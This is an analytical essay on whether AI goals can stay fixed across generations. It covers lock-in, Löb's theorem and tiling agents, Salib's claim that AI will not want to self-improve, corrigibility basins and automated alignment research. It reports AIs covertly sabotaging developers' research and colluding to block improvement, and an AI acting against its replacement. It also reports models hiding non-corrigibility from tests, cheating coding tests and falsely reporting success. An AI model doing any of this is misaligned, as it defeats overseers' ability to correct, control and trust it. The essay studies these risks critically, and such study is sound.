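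The paper only briefly discusses whether lock-in will actually happen. If society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. The yearly chance could instead fall over time, but the paper argues that if stable states became permanently unlikely, that would itself be a kind of stability.

That reply works for their broad definition of lock-in, but it doesn't imply that AI models would stop needing correction. One of their examples of lock-in is a future in which groups settle space in different directions and can never again coordinate. Those groups could keep building new, misaligned models for as long as they lasted.

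The philosopher William MacAskill gives another reason to expect lock-in in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A world government that could secure its power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen periods, each twice as long as the last, cover more than a million years, so a government with a 1% chance of losing power in each period would have an 84% chance of lasting that long. With a 1% chance in every decade instead, it would almost certainly fall within that time. Permanent rule would still require the chance of losing power to keep shrinking from one period to the next.

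### When correct learning changes a goal

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data faithfully and runs its program correctly, but as Finnveden and colleagues point out, it can't prevent a correctly running program from learning something that changes its goals. Humans seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that experience keeps changing, and AGI might store its values the same way.

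Storing a goal in a separate file that learning never touches may not keep its meaning fixed, because the goal refers to things in the world and the system's understanding of those things can change. Suppose an institution has to ensure that every person gets one vote. Centuries later, people can copy their minds into computers, and one candidate makes a million copies of herself before an election. The original instruction is intact, but the people who wrote it never decided whether a copy counts as a person. Researchers call a change like this in an agent's basic concepts an ontological crisis.

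The institution could restart the original mind and consult it. Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that a better-informed system has drifted. The system may contradict something the original stated clearly. The original may reject the system's reasoning after hearing a fair summary. Or the system's conclusions may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

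These tests would probably catch many changes, but they can't always distinguish drift from learning. The original mind may know too little to recognize a good reason for changing its view, or it may have no settled view about copied minds. Once restarted, it would still have to judge a world that the founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the difference between drift and an appropriate response to new facts depends on the goal.

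If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic and keep its systems away from whatever had caused the trouble. It could even ban philosophical inquiry. Finnveden and colleagues note that an incoherent set of values might survive indefinitely if nobody could examine it. They also mention that institutions that take philosophy seriously may all converge on similar behaviour. This would undermine part of their claim, because only institutions that refused to inquire could then lock in whatever values they liked.

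The most extreme option is to stop all technological and social change, so that the institution never faces a situation it hasn't already considered. This possibility explains the high confidence in stability over millions of years. But a society that stopped too early might never learn to leave Earth, where all complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes. Its people would also miss the benefits of further discoveries.

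### Do old systems grow rigid?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that digital immortality would produce stable values. In his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he wrote that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate part that the rest of its learning doesn't change.

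Software is Hanson's main example of how things that don't wear out can still decay. In *Rot*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson explained that engineers build large programs from parts they can change separately. When customers or hardware change, the engineers usually have to adjust several parts to match one another, and after that a change to one part requires changes to the others. As these connections accumulate, the program becomes harder to modify, until somebody discards it and starts again. This can happen even if no stored bit changes by accident. Engineers can reorganize the code to make it more flexible, but Hanson said this works less well each time.

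Callard asked why engineers couldn't make changes without tying the parts together. Hanson had no good answer and appealed to experience writing software. The computer scientist Lemire (2015) had earlier made a similar criticism, that Hanson's view lacked a mechanism. Lemire pointed to a Java programming interface from 1998 or earlier that had become more flexible after repeated updates. So large systems don't always decay, at least over a couple of decades, though that's very short compared with a million years.

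If Hanson is right, rigidity is more likely to end an institution than to change its goals. A system that nobody can modify may keep its goals unchanged until something more adaptable replaces it. That would produce an endless series of systems, each stable for a while. Hanson has written that civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find new ways to drive adaptation.

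The closest *AGI and Lock-in* comes to a reply is its assumption that the institution would be dominant. A rigid institution can survive if it prevents anyone from building a better one, and the paper considers it implausible that a new technology would let a powerless group defeat an institution with a large lead. Stopping all change would also help because, by Hanson's account, software decays as people adapt it to new circumstances. But an institution that keeps learning and expanding would need some other protection from this decay, and *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't show that regular resets would keep it adaptable.

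### Errors that nobody can correct

Every method for preserving a goal also preserves the mistakes in it. Resetting an AI system to a tested state restores any flaw that the tests missed. Copies of the same mind will probably make the same mistakes, so they may vote unanimously for a bad decision. A supervisor that has learned less than the system it oversees may mistake a moral discovery for drift and block it.

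The office assistant described earlier has ten yes-or-no preferences to learn. If its makers lock its goals after nine corrections, it will always get the tenth question wrong. The number of corrections is then finite only because the lock prevents the last one.

A system might start protecting a mistaken goal before its makers intend to make its goals permanent, because the reasons for protecting a finished goal also apply to an unfinished one. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn their values by asking people questions. If an agent expects an answer to change its values, it may avoid the question or phrase it to get a different answer.

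Small errors may sometimes be tolerable. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an AI system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction. It could misjudge some unusual cases and still do its job, as long as it stopped every obvious use and rarely interfered with ordinary life. An institution that governed every part of society for millions of years would have far more opportunities to cause harm through a small error.

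People who could lock in a system's goals would also have to decide when to do it. Suppose today's best system has a 20% chance of having seriously wrong goals, and each further generation halves that chance but carries its own 1% chance of disaster. Locking in today's system would then mean a 20% chance of disaster. Waiting four generations would lower the total risk to about 5%, but waiting twenty would raise it again to about 18%. With these invented numbers, the risk is high if people stop too soon or continue long after further improvement has become negligible.

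MacAskill expects events this century to determine a substantial part of how good or bad the long-term future will be. He estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities differ, will fall by about a third, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that such events could have lasting effects but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether they would make the future better or worse on average.

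Some forms of lock-in look clearly bad. A dictator with AI soldiers and an unlimited lifespan might never face an opposing view, and MacAskill thinks people who seek such power are more likely than average to be cruel. Lock-in could also do harm without a dictator. If people could choose the values of their children or of the AI systems they built, each generation might pass on its moral errors exactly. Past generations have corrected some of their parents' errors partly because they didn't inherit all of their parents' values.

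A society that can't make anything permanent can't permanently protect human rights or rule out a future tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues suggest fixing some things while leaving room for approved kinds of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses about a good future, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see.

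Even a partial lock-in would need someone to enforce it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposed a long period of reflection in which humanity would be safe from disaster and delay irreversible choices. Hanson objected that any central power strong enough to protect that period and limit competition might impose its own values instead.

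## Would an AI system trust the successors it builds?

Even if an AI system stores its goal perfectly, a successor it builds may not share it. When the successor is more capable, the system has to judge it without being able to predict its decisions. If the system can find good grounds for trust, its goals could pass unchanged through many generations. Otherwise, it has to take a risk with each new successor or stop building them.

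Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, have studied this problem using mathematical logic since about 2012. Their model is much simpler than any real AI system, but it makes one difficulty precise.

### Reasoning about a smarter system

*Vingean reflection*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. People who couldn't predict its moves still knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. That gave them good reason to believe it would try to win and do so effectively.

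An AI system would have to think about a smarter successor abstractly, because a system that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. The standard model of a rational agent, which calculates the expected value of every option, violates this principle. To evaluate building a successor, such an agent would have to work through everything the successor might do.

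Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that act only on formal proofs. They thought real AI systems were unlikely to work this way. But a proof can cover every action of a certain kind without listing them, and they considered formal proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose an AI system manages a company's archive and must never lose a file. It takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action will lose no file. It can't predict the actions of a faster successor that follows the same policy with the same axioms. To hand over the archive to that successor, it therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action will lose no file, the action will lose no file.

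The system cannot prove this guarantee in general, even though it already behaves as if the guarantee were true. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X. So T can prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct only when it can prove the statement anyway.

To see why, let X be the false statement "wiping the archive loses no file", and suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X". Logicians can build a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then X". The following argument uses only T.

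1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that T proves L.
2. L states that X follows from exactly this, so T proves X.
3. By the starting assumption, X is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 have shown that if T proves L, then X. But that is what L states, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T proves L, X follows by the same steps. So T has proved X.

An archive manager whose axioms gave it the general guarantee could therefore prove that any action is safe, including wiping the archive. A reliable system can't have this guarantee for its own axioms, a limit researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

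### A line of three generations

A system can still have the guarantee for axioms weaker than its own. Call the original axioms T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the rule that whatever T₀ proves about lost files is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same rule for T₁. If T₀ is sound, so are T₁ and T₂, because the rule added to each covers only what the previous set of axioms proves, not what the new set proves.

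Generation 1 reasons with T₂. It can approve a second generation that reasons with T₁, since T₂ includes the guarantee for T₁. Generation 2 can then approve a third that reasons with T₀. But generation 3 has no guarantee for T₀, so it can't approve a fourth generation that also reasons with T₀. It may be able to guarantee some weaker part of T₀, but a finite supply of such parts would also run out. A line that started with T₁₀₀ would reach T₀ after 100 handovers.

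Each successor can also prove fewer facts than its predecessor, even if it is faster. The sequence would stop at the third generation if that system couldn't prove the fourth was safe, even if the fourth was perfectly safe.

### Two ways around the obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft paper in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on repairs. They call approving such a line of similar successors "tiling". According to the abstract, the paper's technical methods avoid the obstacle but only partially address the underlying puzzles.

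One method uses an endless series of proof systems in which each system conditionally trusts the next. System n includes the rule "if no number up to n encodes a contradiction in standard set theory, then whatever system n + 1 proves is true". Each generation can check its finite list of numbers, find no contradiction, and so trust the next system. The series avoids contradicting itself because ordinary arithmetic can't rule out that the check fails at some enormous number, where the chain of trust would end.

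The other method, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same written axioms. These contain a symbol K for an unspecified whole number, and each generation trusts its successor with K − 1 in place of K. Because the number is unspecified, no generation can be identified as the last. But K is still finite, so each generation can prove slightly less than the one before, and the agents can guarantee only a limited amount about an endless future.

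In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to bring a related idea into HOL, a logical system for checking proofs by computer. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collected one external and two internal reviews of that work. According to one assessment at the time, HOL still seemed to lack a working checker for the proof system they had formalized, and it was hard to predict how far the methods could go in practice. Follow-up work went slowly.

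After a MIRI workshop, Demski (2015) wrote in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* that the existing solutions handled both of the field's test problems but were still by no means satisfactory. Progress was harder because there was no agreed example on which they failed. The draft on tiling agents had also raised two problems that the logical repairs didn't solve. These concern agents that deal in probabilities and agents with limited computing power, and any real AI system is both.

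Researchers also tried to keep the same proof system in every generation and use Löb's theorem to the agents' advantage. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a series of agents that can each quit, blow up or hand over to the next. Sensible agents would keep handing over for ever. The agents look for proofs about their options in a fixed order, and with some orders, Löb's theorem provides a shortcut to trusting the next agent. But if an agent has to consider blowing up before it correctly understands what handing over would achieve, the trust fails. The post concludes that such shortcuts aren't a robust foundation, which seems right because safety would depend on the order in which the agents search for proofs.

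### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust causes the opposite problem. Suppose a new AI system takes over every morning, and one of these systems has to press a button once, on any day. Each system may leave the button alone if it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed.

If today's system fully trusts its successors, it can reason that tomorrow's system will either press the button or leave it, and will leave it only with a proof that the button gets pressed later. Today's system trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that it can leave the button alone. If every later system reasons the same way, no system ever presses the button.

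The paradox, the second of the field's test problems, arises only if the line of successors is endless. If the last day were known, the final system would have to press the button, and what the earlier systems had proved would be true. The counter K also prevents the paradox, because each handover uses up one unit of a finite number. The endless series of proof systems has no such protection, and it can be free of contradictions and still prove something false about an infinite future.

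A participant in the discussion under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* called this infinite buck-passing and suggested that discounting, which means valuing later outcomes less, would probably fix it. If pressing the button loses 1% of its value each day, pressing it after a year is worth about 2.6% as much as pressing it now. Waiting forever is worth nothing, so today's system presses it.

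The cure has a drawback, which the same participant raised by asking whether a wonderful civilization that eventually died could be almost as good as one that never ended, provided it lasted long enough. An agent that discounts by 1% a year has to answer yes, because everything after the first 459 years makes up less than 1% of the total value it counts.

Real developers could procrastinate in a similar way without using any proofs. Each generation of AI might leave the hardest part of alignment to the next, for the plausible reason that the next will be better at it.

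### Agents that make small mistakes

In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument about goal preservation into a theorem. They showed that a perfectly rational agent keeps its goals even if it can rewrite itself in any way, provided it considers how a rewrite would change its later behaviour and judges the results by its present goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best available action and knows its environment perfectly.

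*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when an agent falls slightly short of this. In the paper's model, an agent gains between 0 and 1 units of value at each step and multiplies the value of each further step by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, it can expect at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100 units from any moment onward.

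Now let the agent sometimes choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to ε. If it can't rewrite itself, the possible loss stays at about ε however long it runs. If it can, the worst possible loss by step t is

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term comes from discounting. A rewrite that will lose the agent L units from step t onward lowers the value the agent sees today by only γᵗ⁻¹L. The agent may accept the rewrite as long as this reduction is no more than ε, so L can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.03 units at step 100, 1.5 at step 500, and all 100 by step 918.

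Heavier discounting, the usual remedy for procrastination, speeds up the worst-case drift of an agent that chooses imperfectly. If γ is 0.9 and the permitted mistake is the same share of the maximum value, all value could be lost by step 89.

The result is different for an agent that always chooses the best action by its own judgment but is slightly wrong about what people want, how the world works or how much to discount the future. Its losses don't grow with time, because it pursues its slightly wrong aims perfectly and sees no reason to change them, but they can be large from the start. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, the formula of Tětek and colleagues gives a worst-case loss of 2 units out of 100. An error parameter of 1% in its beliefs allows a loss of about 99.5.

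These are worst cases, not predictions for every such agent. The paper also assumes that the agent can rewrite itself at any moment and that nobody can correct it. People who kept correcting the system might stop the deterioration long before step 918. Still, the result undermines the hope that an almost perfectly rational agent would almost perfectly preserve its goals, since the small difference can grow exponentially.

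### Work since 2025

Research on the formal problem has continued on a small scale. LessWrong's topic page *Tiling Agents* lists two posts from January 2025 on a lecture series by Abram Demski and one from May 2025 in which James Payor works through a small tiling result.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of undated research notes, builds on a 2025 result that relied on a strong assumption about how well an agent knows which choice will later turn out best. The notes allow this knowledge to be off by up to ε and find that the error carries over to the final result without growing. This is much milder than the exponential loss above, though it concerns a different kind of error. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will tile. For that, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, across all the rewrites it might consider. Even this may not be enough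 over an endless sequence if each rewrite could lose as much as the current error, because the errors, like hazards, would also need to have a finite sum.

A more practical approach is to keep whatever judges the changes outside the process being changed. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a program should be allowed to modify itself only if each modification comes with a proof. According to the paper, progress in software verification and large language models makes this look more feasible, and the requirement would let people prove properties of systems that keep rewriting themselves. A comment under Demski's *Seeking collaborators* (2024) suggests that the Löbian obstacle might matter less if some top level of the learning process stays fixed while the AI beneath it becomes very powerful.

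In the archive example, a separate checker with fixed axioms could examine every new generation, and no generation could alter the checker. Generation 3 then wouldn't have to trust generation 4's approvals, because generation 4 wouldn't approve anything. The line could continue as long as somebody could supply the proofs. But nobody could improve the checker without facing the original problem again, and the checker would protect only the properties that people manage to write down. It's easy to state that a system loses no file, but harder to state that it does what its developers intend, and nobody knows how to prove that of a neural network.

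### A reason to build no successor

An AI system that lacked both proofs and any other good grounds for trust might simply decline to build a successor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this is likely. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts the standard argument that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would endanger humans, and applies it to an AI that is thinking of building a better one. The case has three premises:

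- An AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear the result.
- AIs that recognize this danger are more likely to appear than AIs that don't, or that have already solved alignment.
- Such AIs could cooperate to prevent improvement, even if each faced pressure to go ahead.

For the first premise, Salib considers an AI trained to produce paper clips. If it trains a successor with a copy of its own scoring function, and that function credits each system only with the clips it makes itself, it creates a stronger competitor. Sharing a single scoring function between the two doesn't solve the problem either, because training may have taught the first AI to value something slightly different from what the function rewards. Suppose it learned to value bending metal into clips. Its successor, trained on the same scores, finds that casting them is more efficient and learns to value casting.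 The successor scores higher, but it is a disaster for the first AI's goals.

To avoid this, the first AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of parameters and transfer them, which is much the same problem humans face. An AI that retrains itself faces the same danger as one that builds a separate system.

The second premise depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving AI, recognizing the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved system.

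| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does, according to Salib | Danger to humans at first sight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing danger, improving, aligning | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Recognizing danger, aligning, improving | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improving, recognizing danger, aligning | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, recognizing danger | Improves without pause | High |
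| Aligning first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects the order in the first row, because easier abilities should usually come first. Most people can follow the argument that misaligned AI is dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Similarly, GPT-4 could explain the danger in 2024 but wasn't very good at machine learning research. The dangerous orders would be likely only if alignment were surprisingly easy, which would also be good for humans.

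Salib therefore predicts that once AI reaches roughly human level, progress should level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". Humans would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

The third premise has some support from game theory. At first there would be few AIs, and they might show each other their code or recognize a rival as an exact copy. Löb's theorem makes it hard for an AI to trust its successor, but it can help an AI trust a rival. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, that is enough for such a proof to exist. Critch (2016) describes this kind of cooperation as much more robust than earlier schemes, because the programs don't have to be identical. But people can't yet prove much about what a large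 neural network will do by reading its parameters, and Salib acknowledges that AIs might find each other's code just as hard to understand.

Cooperation among AIs also wouldn't stop humans from building new models. Salib suggests that the AIs might stop them covertly, by corrupting research data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. It would be worrying if the sequence ended this way, because systems willing to sabotage their developers would be in a position to decide what happened next.

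### Improvement without handing over

An AI could become more capable without putting a new agent in charge. It could run on faster chips, add memory or learn to use new tools. Critics of Salib's argument have also suggested that it could make temporary copies of itself and delete each one after a single task, or change itself in small steps and restore a backup if a test showed that its goals had changed.

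Salib argues that many copies of an AI working together may behave in ways that none of them intends, as the members of a large organization do. The copies would also be competitors if each valued "the metal that I bend," meaning the metal bent by that particular copy. Better hardware is safer, but an AI that had to build a chip factory would be more likely to attract attention, and a large increase in speed might change its priorities. A system whose goals had changed would no longer want to restore the old ones from a backup.

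That last answer is convincing only if the changed system controls the backup. If a separate program ran the tests and held the old version, the new version's wishes wouldn't matter until it could deceive that program or seize the backup. The safer methods probably also improve an AI less than full retraining would. But small gains could make an AI better at checking the next change, so Salib's argument seems stronger against large leaps than against gradual improvement.

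### Models without strong goals to protect

Both Salib's argument and the formal models assume an agent that cares about future outcomes. Several participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025) doubted that this describes the first systems that will be able to build successors. One gave the example of an AI agent asked to speed up code for graphics chips. The agent, they argued, would work out which operations to combine and test the result, and would be very unlikely to sabotage the code because it might help train a competing AI.

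KvmanThinking replied with the usual argument for goal preservation. Others objected that this argument assumes a single stable goal, and a language model may not behave as though it has one. One of them still expected repeated self-modification to eventually produce systems that protect their goals, even if the first systems were incoherent. If so, reluctance to build successors might appear only after many generations had been built.

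In 2026, Conitzer tried a simple experiment as an ordinary user, asking an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt that gave no real detail on how. When asked to improve the small model, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success.

This is weak evidence about Salib's central case, because the new model was far less capable than the AI that made it and posed no threat to it. Even a system that feared superior successors could have agreed. Everyday AI development is better evidence, because the models that already help to make new ones do so even though they can explain why a misaligned successor would be dangerous.

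Salib would probably answer that a system with no sense of its own goals isn't improving "itself" in the relevant way, since the paper excludes such tools from its argument. That may save the argument, but it has little bearing on whether new generations keep coming, because a system can help build a new model without having any stake in the outcome. Pu and colleagues add a practical worry that researchers studying systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus more on capability gains than on whether safety constraints survive and people can still intervene.

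### Pressure to go ahead

A participant in the same discussion imagined 100 AI agents, 99 of which refused to build a more capable successor because it might not advance their goals. The remaining one would build it, either because it didn't care or because it wrongly believed that the successor would share its goals. Even if each of 100 agents independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be only 37%. Another participant said that once models can improve AI, their makers will have them do it.

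An AI that cared about its goals might also gamble on building a successor. Suppose it can achieve 1 unit of value by staying as it is, while a successor would achieve 10 units if it shared the AI's goals and none if it didn't. Building the successor is then worthwhile, on average, if the chance of success is above 10%. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that somebody else will soon replace the AI with a system that achieves nothing it values, and that acting first would prevent this. Staying as it is would then be worth only 0.1 units on average, so any chance of success above 1% is enough. Developers already replace their models every few months, so a model with lasting goals might have little to lose by trying. Salib instead concludes from the same fact that an AI facing replacement has an extra reason to hold back human research. The AI's choice would depend on whether it thought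 sabotage or building a successor was more likely to work.

Refusal would be most useful to humans if the AI already shared their goals. Such a system would avoid handing power to a successor it couldn't align, and it could warn its developers instead of obstructing them. If its goals differed from those of humans, it would refuse only until it learned how to build successors that faithfully kept its own goals. Once it built them, humans would have no further chance to correct those goals.

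## Do alignment errors shrink or build up across generations?

An AI system that wanted people to correct it would try to give its successors goals closer to what people want, rather than use them to preserve its own. Each generation could then have fewer faults than the one before, and new models could keep arriving while needing less and less correction. Whether this happens depends on how much error each successor inherits and how much new error it introduces.

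### A system that helps to correct itself

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction. Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word broadly, for a system that helps people find and fix the mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control.

Suppose an AI office assistant wrongly believes it may delete old files without asking, and its developers let it help design its replacement. An assistant that cared only about its own preferences would pass the belief on, and later generations might distort it further. A corrigible assistant would want the replacement to share the developers' preferences. It might not realize it was wrong about the files, but it would know that the developers wanted a system that understood them better, so it would help them check.

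Christiano concludes that many imperfect systems would develop toward the same good result. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to the same end a basin of attraction. Developers would only have to build a system good enough to start inside the basin. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a small step to the side does little harm.

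This partly answers Omohundro's argument that almost any agent will protect its goals. If an agent wants to satisfy its overseer's current preferences, and the overseer wants to be able to change the agent, resisting the change would defeat the agent's purpose. Christiano thinks an AI system could learn this without an accurate picture of human values, because it's fairly easy to predict that people don't want an AI to lie to them or ignore the off switch.

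However, the reason an AI accepts correction matters. An agent might share its overseer's long-term goals and accept correction only because that serves those goals. If its version of the goals is slightly wrong, it will at some point expect correction to get in the way, and it and the overseer will become adversaries. *Corrigibility* extends this warning to systems that infer human values from evidence, if their conclusions differ slightly from what people would conclude on reflection. This is a problem for another version of the basin argument. That version, in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, relies on an AI's estimate of human values converging to the truth as it learns.

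Christiano called the argument "not at all formal" and accepted that some small changes to an AI would still make it stop being corrigible. Yudkowsky had worried that a system might accept correction while less capable than humans, then behave very differently when it reconsidered the idea at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasoned, so the system wouldn't treat it as a separate principle to reconsider. In 2017, neither had a system on which to test this.

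### What the basin needs, in numbers

Let eₖ be the error of generation k, meaning the share of its decisions that go against what the people responsible for it intend. A simple model of the next generation is

eₖ₊₁ = c·eₖ + n

where c is the share of the error that the successor inherits and n is the new error that comes with it. This is an illustration and not a measured law. Nobody knows c or n for real AI models, and real faults differ too much in kind and seriousness to fit on one scale.

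Suppose the first system gets 10% of its decisions wrong, so e₀ = 0.1. If c = 0.5, the developers and the current system together remove half of the remaining error each time they build a successor. If n = 0, successors introduce no new errors, so the error rates are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.2. If each generation makes 1,000 decisions, 200 decisions go wrong across the endless sequence, and the first system makes half of them.

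Now let n = 0.01, perhaps because each model's new abilities bring faults that affect 1% of its decisions. The error falls toward 0.02, where each successor gains as much error as it loses. About 20 in every 1,000 decisions keep going wrong, so the total number of wrong decisions grows without limit, even though the developers remove old faults as well as before.

If c is above one, each system makes its inherited faults worse. For example, a model with slightly wrong goals might choose training data that favours those goals. If c = 1.1 and nothing else adds error, the error doubles about every seven generations, and by the 25th successor every decision is wrong.

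| c | n | Wrong decisions per 1,000 after ten successors | Total over the first 100 systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 20 | 2,160 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 259 | about 84,800 |

With c fixed below one, the total error stays finite only if the new errors also add up to a finite amount. For example, if n starts at 0.01 and halves with every generation, the total is 0.24. For the sequence to settle down, a system must therefore help to remove old faults, and its makers must also keep getting better at avoiding new ones.

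The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a more pessimistic calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. If an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. Clark's figures fit the same equation with e₀ = 0, c = 0.999 and n = 0.001, so each generation loses a thousandth of the remaining accuracy and corrects none of the error it inherited. If each generation instead corrected half of the inherited error, with the same n, accuracy would settle at 99.8%. Clark's example and Christiano's ravine therefore differ mainly in c, the share of old error that survives.

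The equation treats c as constant, but errors shrink only inside the basin. Suppose c is 0.5 while the error is below 0.2 and 1.5 above that. An error that has settled at 0.02 stays there if each generation adds 0.01. But if a single generation adds 0.2, the error reaches 0.21, which is outside the basin, and grows from there. If every generation has the same chance of such a jump, the cumulative risk of leaving the basin rises with each generation, however quickly small errors shrink.

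### Faults that testing doesn't reveal

Developers can correct only the faults they notice. Suppose the initial error is 0.1, and 80% of it shows up in tests. Developers halve that part in each generation, while the other 20% never shows up and passes on unchanged. After ten generations, alignment looks almost solved because the visible error has fallen from 0.08 to less than 0.0001, but the total error is still about 0.02.

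Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that something like this will happen. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and poor handling. To prepare for the storm, the builders need a theory of how waves, salt and ageing differ from anything on the lake, and have to strengthen the ship against stresses they have never observed.

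An AI system's alignment would come under strain after it had helped with many large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about what it wanted. It might then be able to satisfy a desire that seemed unattainable during testing. It might also examine its habit of deferring to people and decide not to endorse that habit. Developers usually deal with bad behaviour by training the model on examples of it, which makes the behaviour disappear from tests. Gillen points out that they can't tell whether this has removed the cause or only taught the model to pass the tests.

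A corrigible system would want to warn its developers about such faults, but it can't report what it hasn't discovered. Gillen expects it to be guessing about its own future changes much as the developers are. Developers could try to go through the changes slowly, testing and retraining throughout. Gillen answers that a system above human level would probably know when people were testing it, so if it came to prefer being less corrigible, it might not show this.

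Gillen agrees that each fault developers fix improves the odds, but expects the benefit to run out quickly and considers this approach nearly certain to fail. Gillen reached this view by imagining faults that would pass every test and roughly judging how likely they are, and acknowledges that someone looking for such faults may overestimate them. The argument is a good reason not to treat a falling number of visible faults as proof that c is below one, but it doesn't establish how much hidden error there is.

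### Leaving alignment research to the current generation

If people can't find the hidden faults, more capable AI systems might. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation does alignment research for the next. The plan starts with an agent that isn't scheming, meaning it isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Many copies of this agent work with people to align a second, slightly more capable agent, and together they estimate the probability that the second agent is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the second agent, and it joins the team that assesses the third. People hand over more of the work each time.

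The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, in which case people at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus instead on the danger that honest agents might produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong.

They expect this because much alignment research lacks a clear test of success. Developers can't test whether a model would cause a catastrophe by giving it a real chance to do so, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and then judge how much the results mean. Human judgement on such questions can be consistently mistaken. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. The delay was tolerable in physics, but an overconfident safety assessment may lead developers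 to put a misaligned AI into use before anyone discovers the error.

AI could also make such errors harder to catch. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some would be mistakes no human would think to look for. An agent might name a test file in a way that lets the model being tested recognize a test for scheming. And if agents start to design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure would affect all later research that relies on it.

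Even correct studies can together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming agent. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten billion. But if all ten share an assumption about how AI models work, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and makes every study useless, the chance that all ten miss the agent is about 5%. Agents with the same weights and training data may share many assumptions that neither they nor their reviewers have noticed.

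Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often such errors would happen, but they cite signs of the problem in recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch most errors like these. One remedy the researchers discuss is training agents on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to harder ones, though developers can't directly check whether it has. Another is splitting hard questions into parts that people can judge, but existing methods don't deal well with evidence that shares a source of error. The researchers also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

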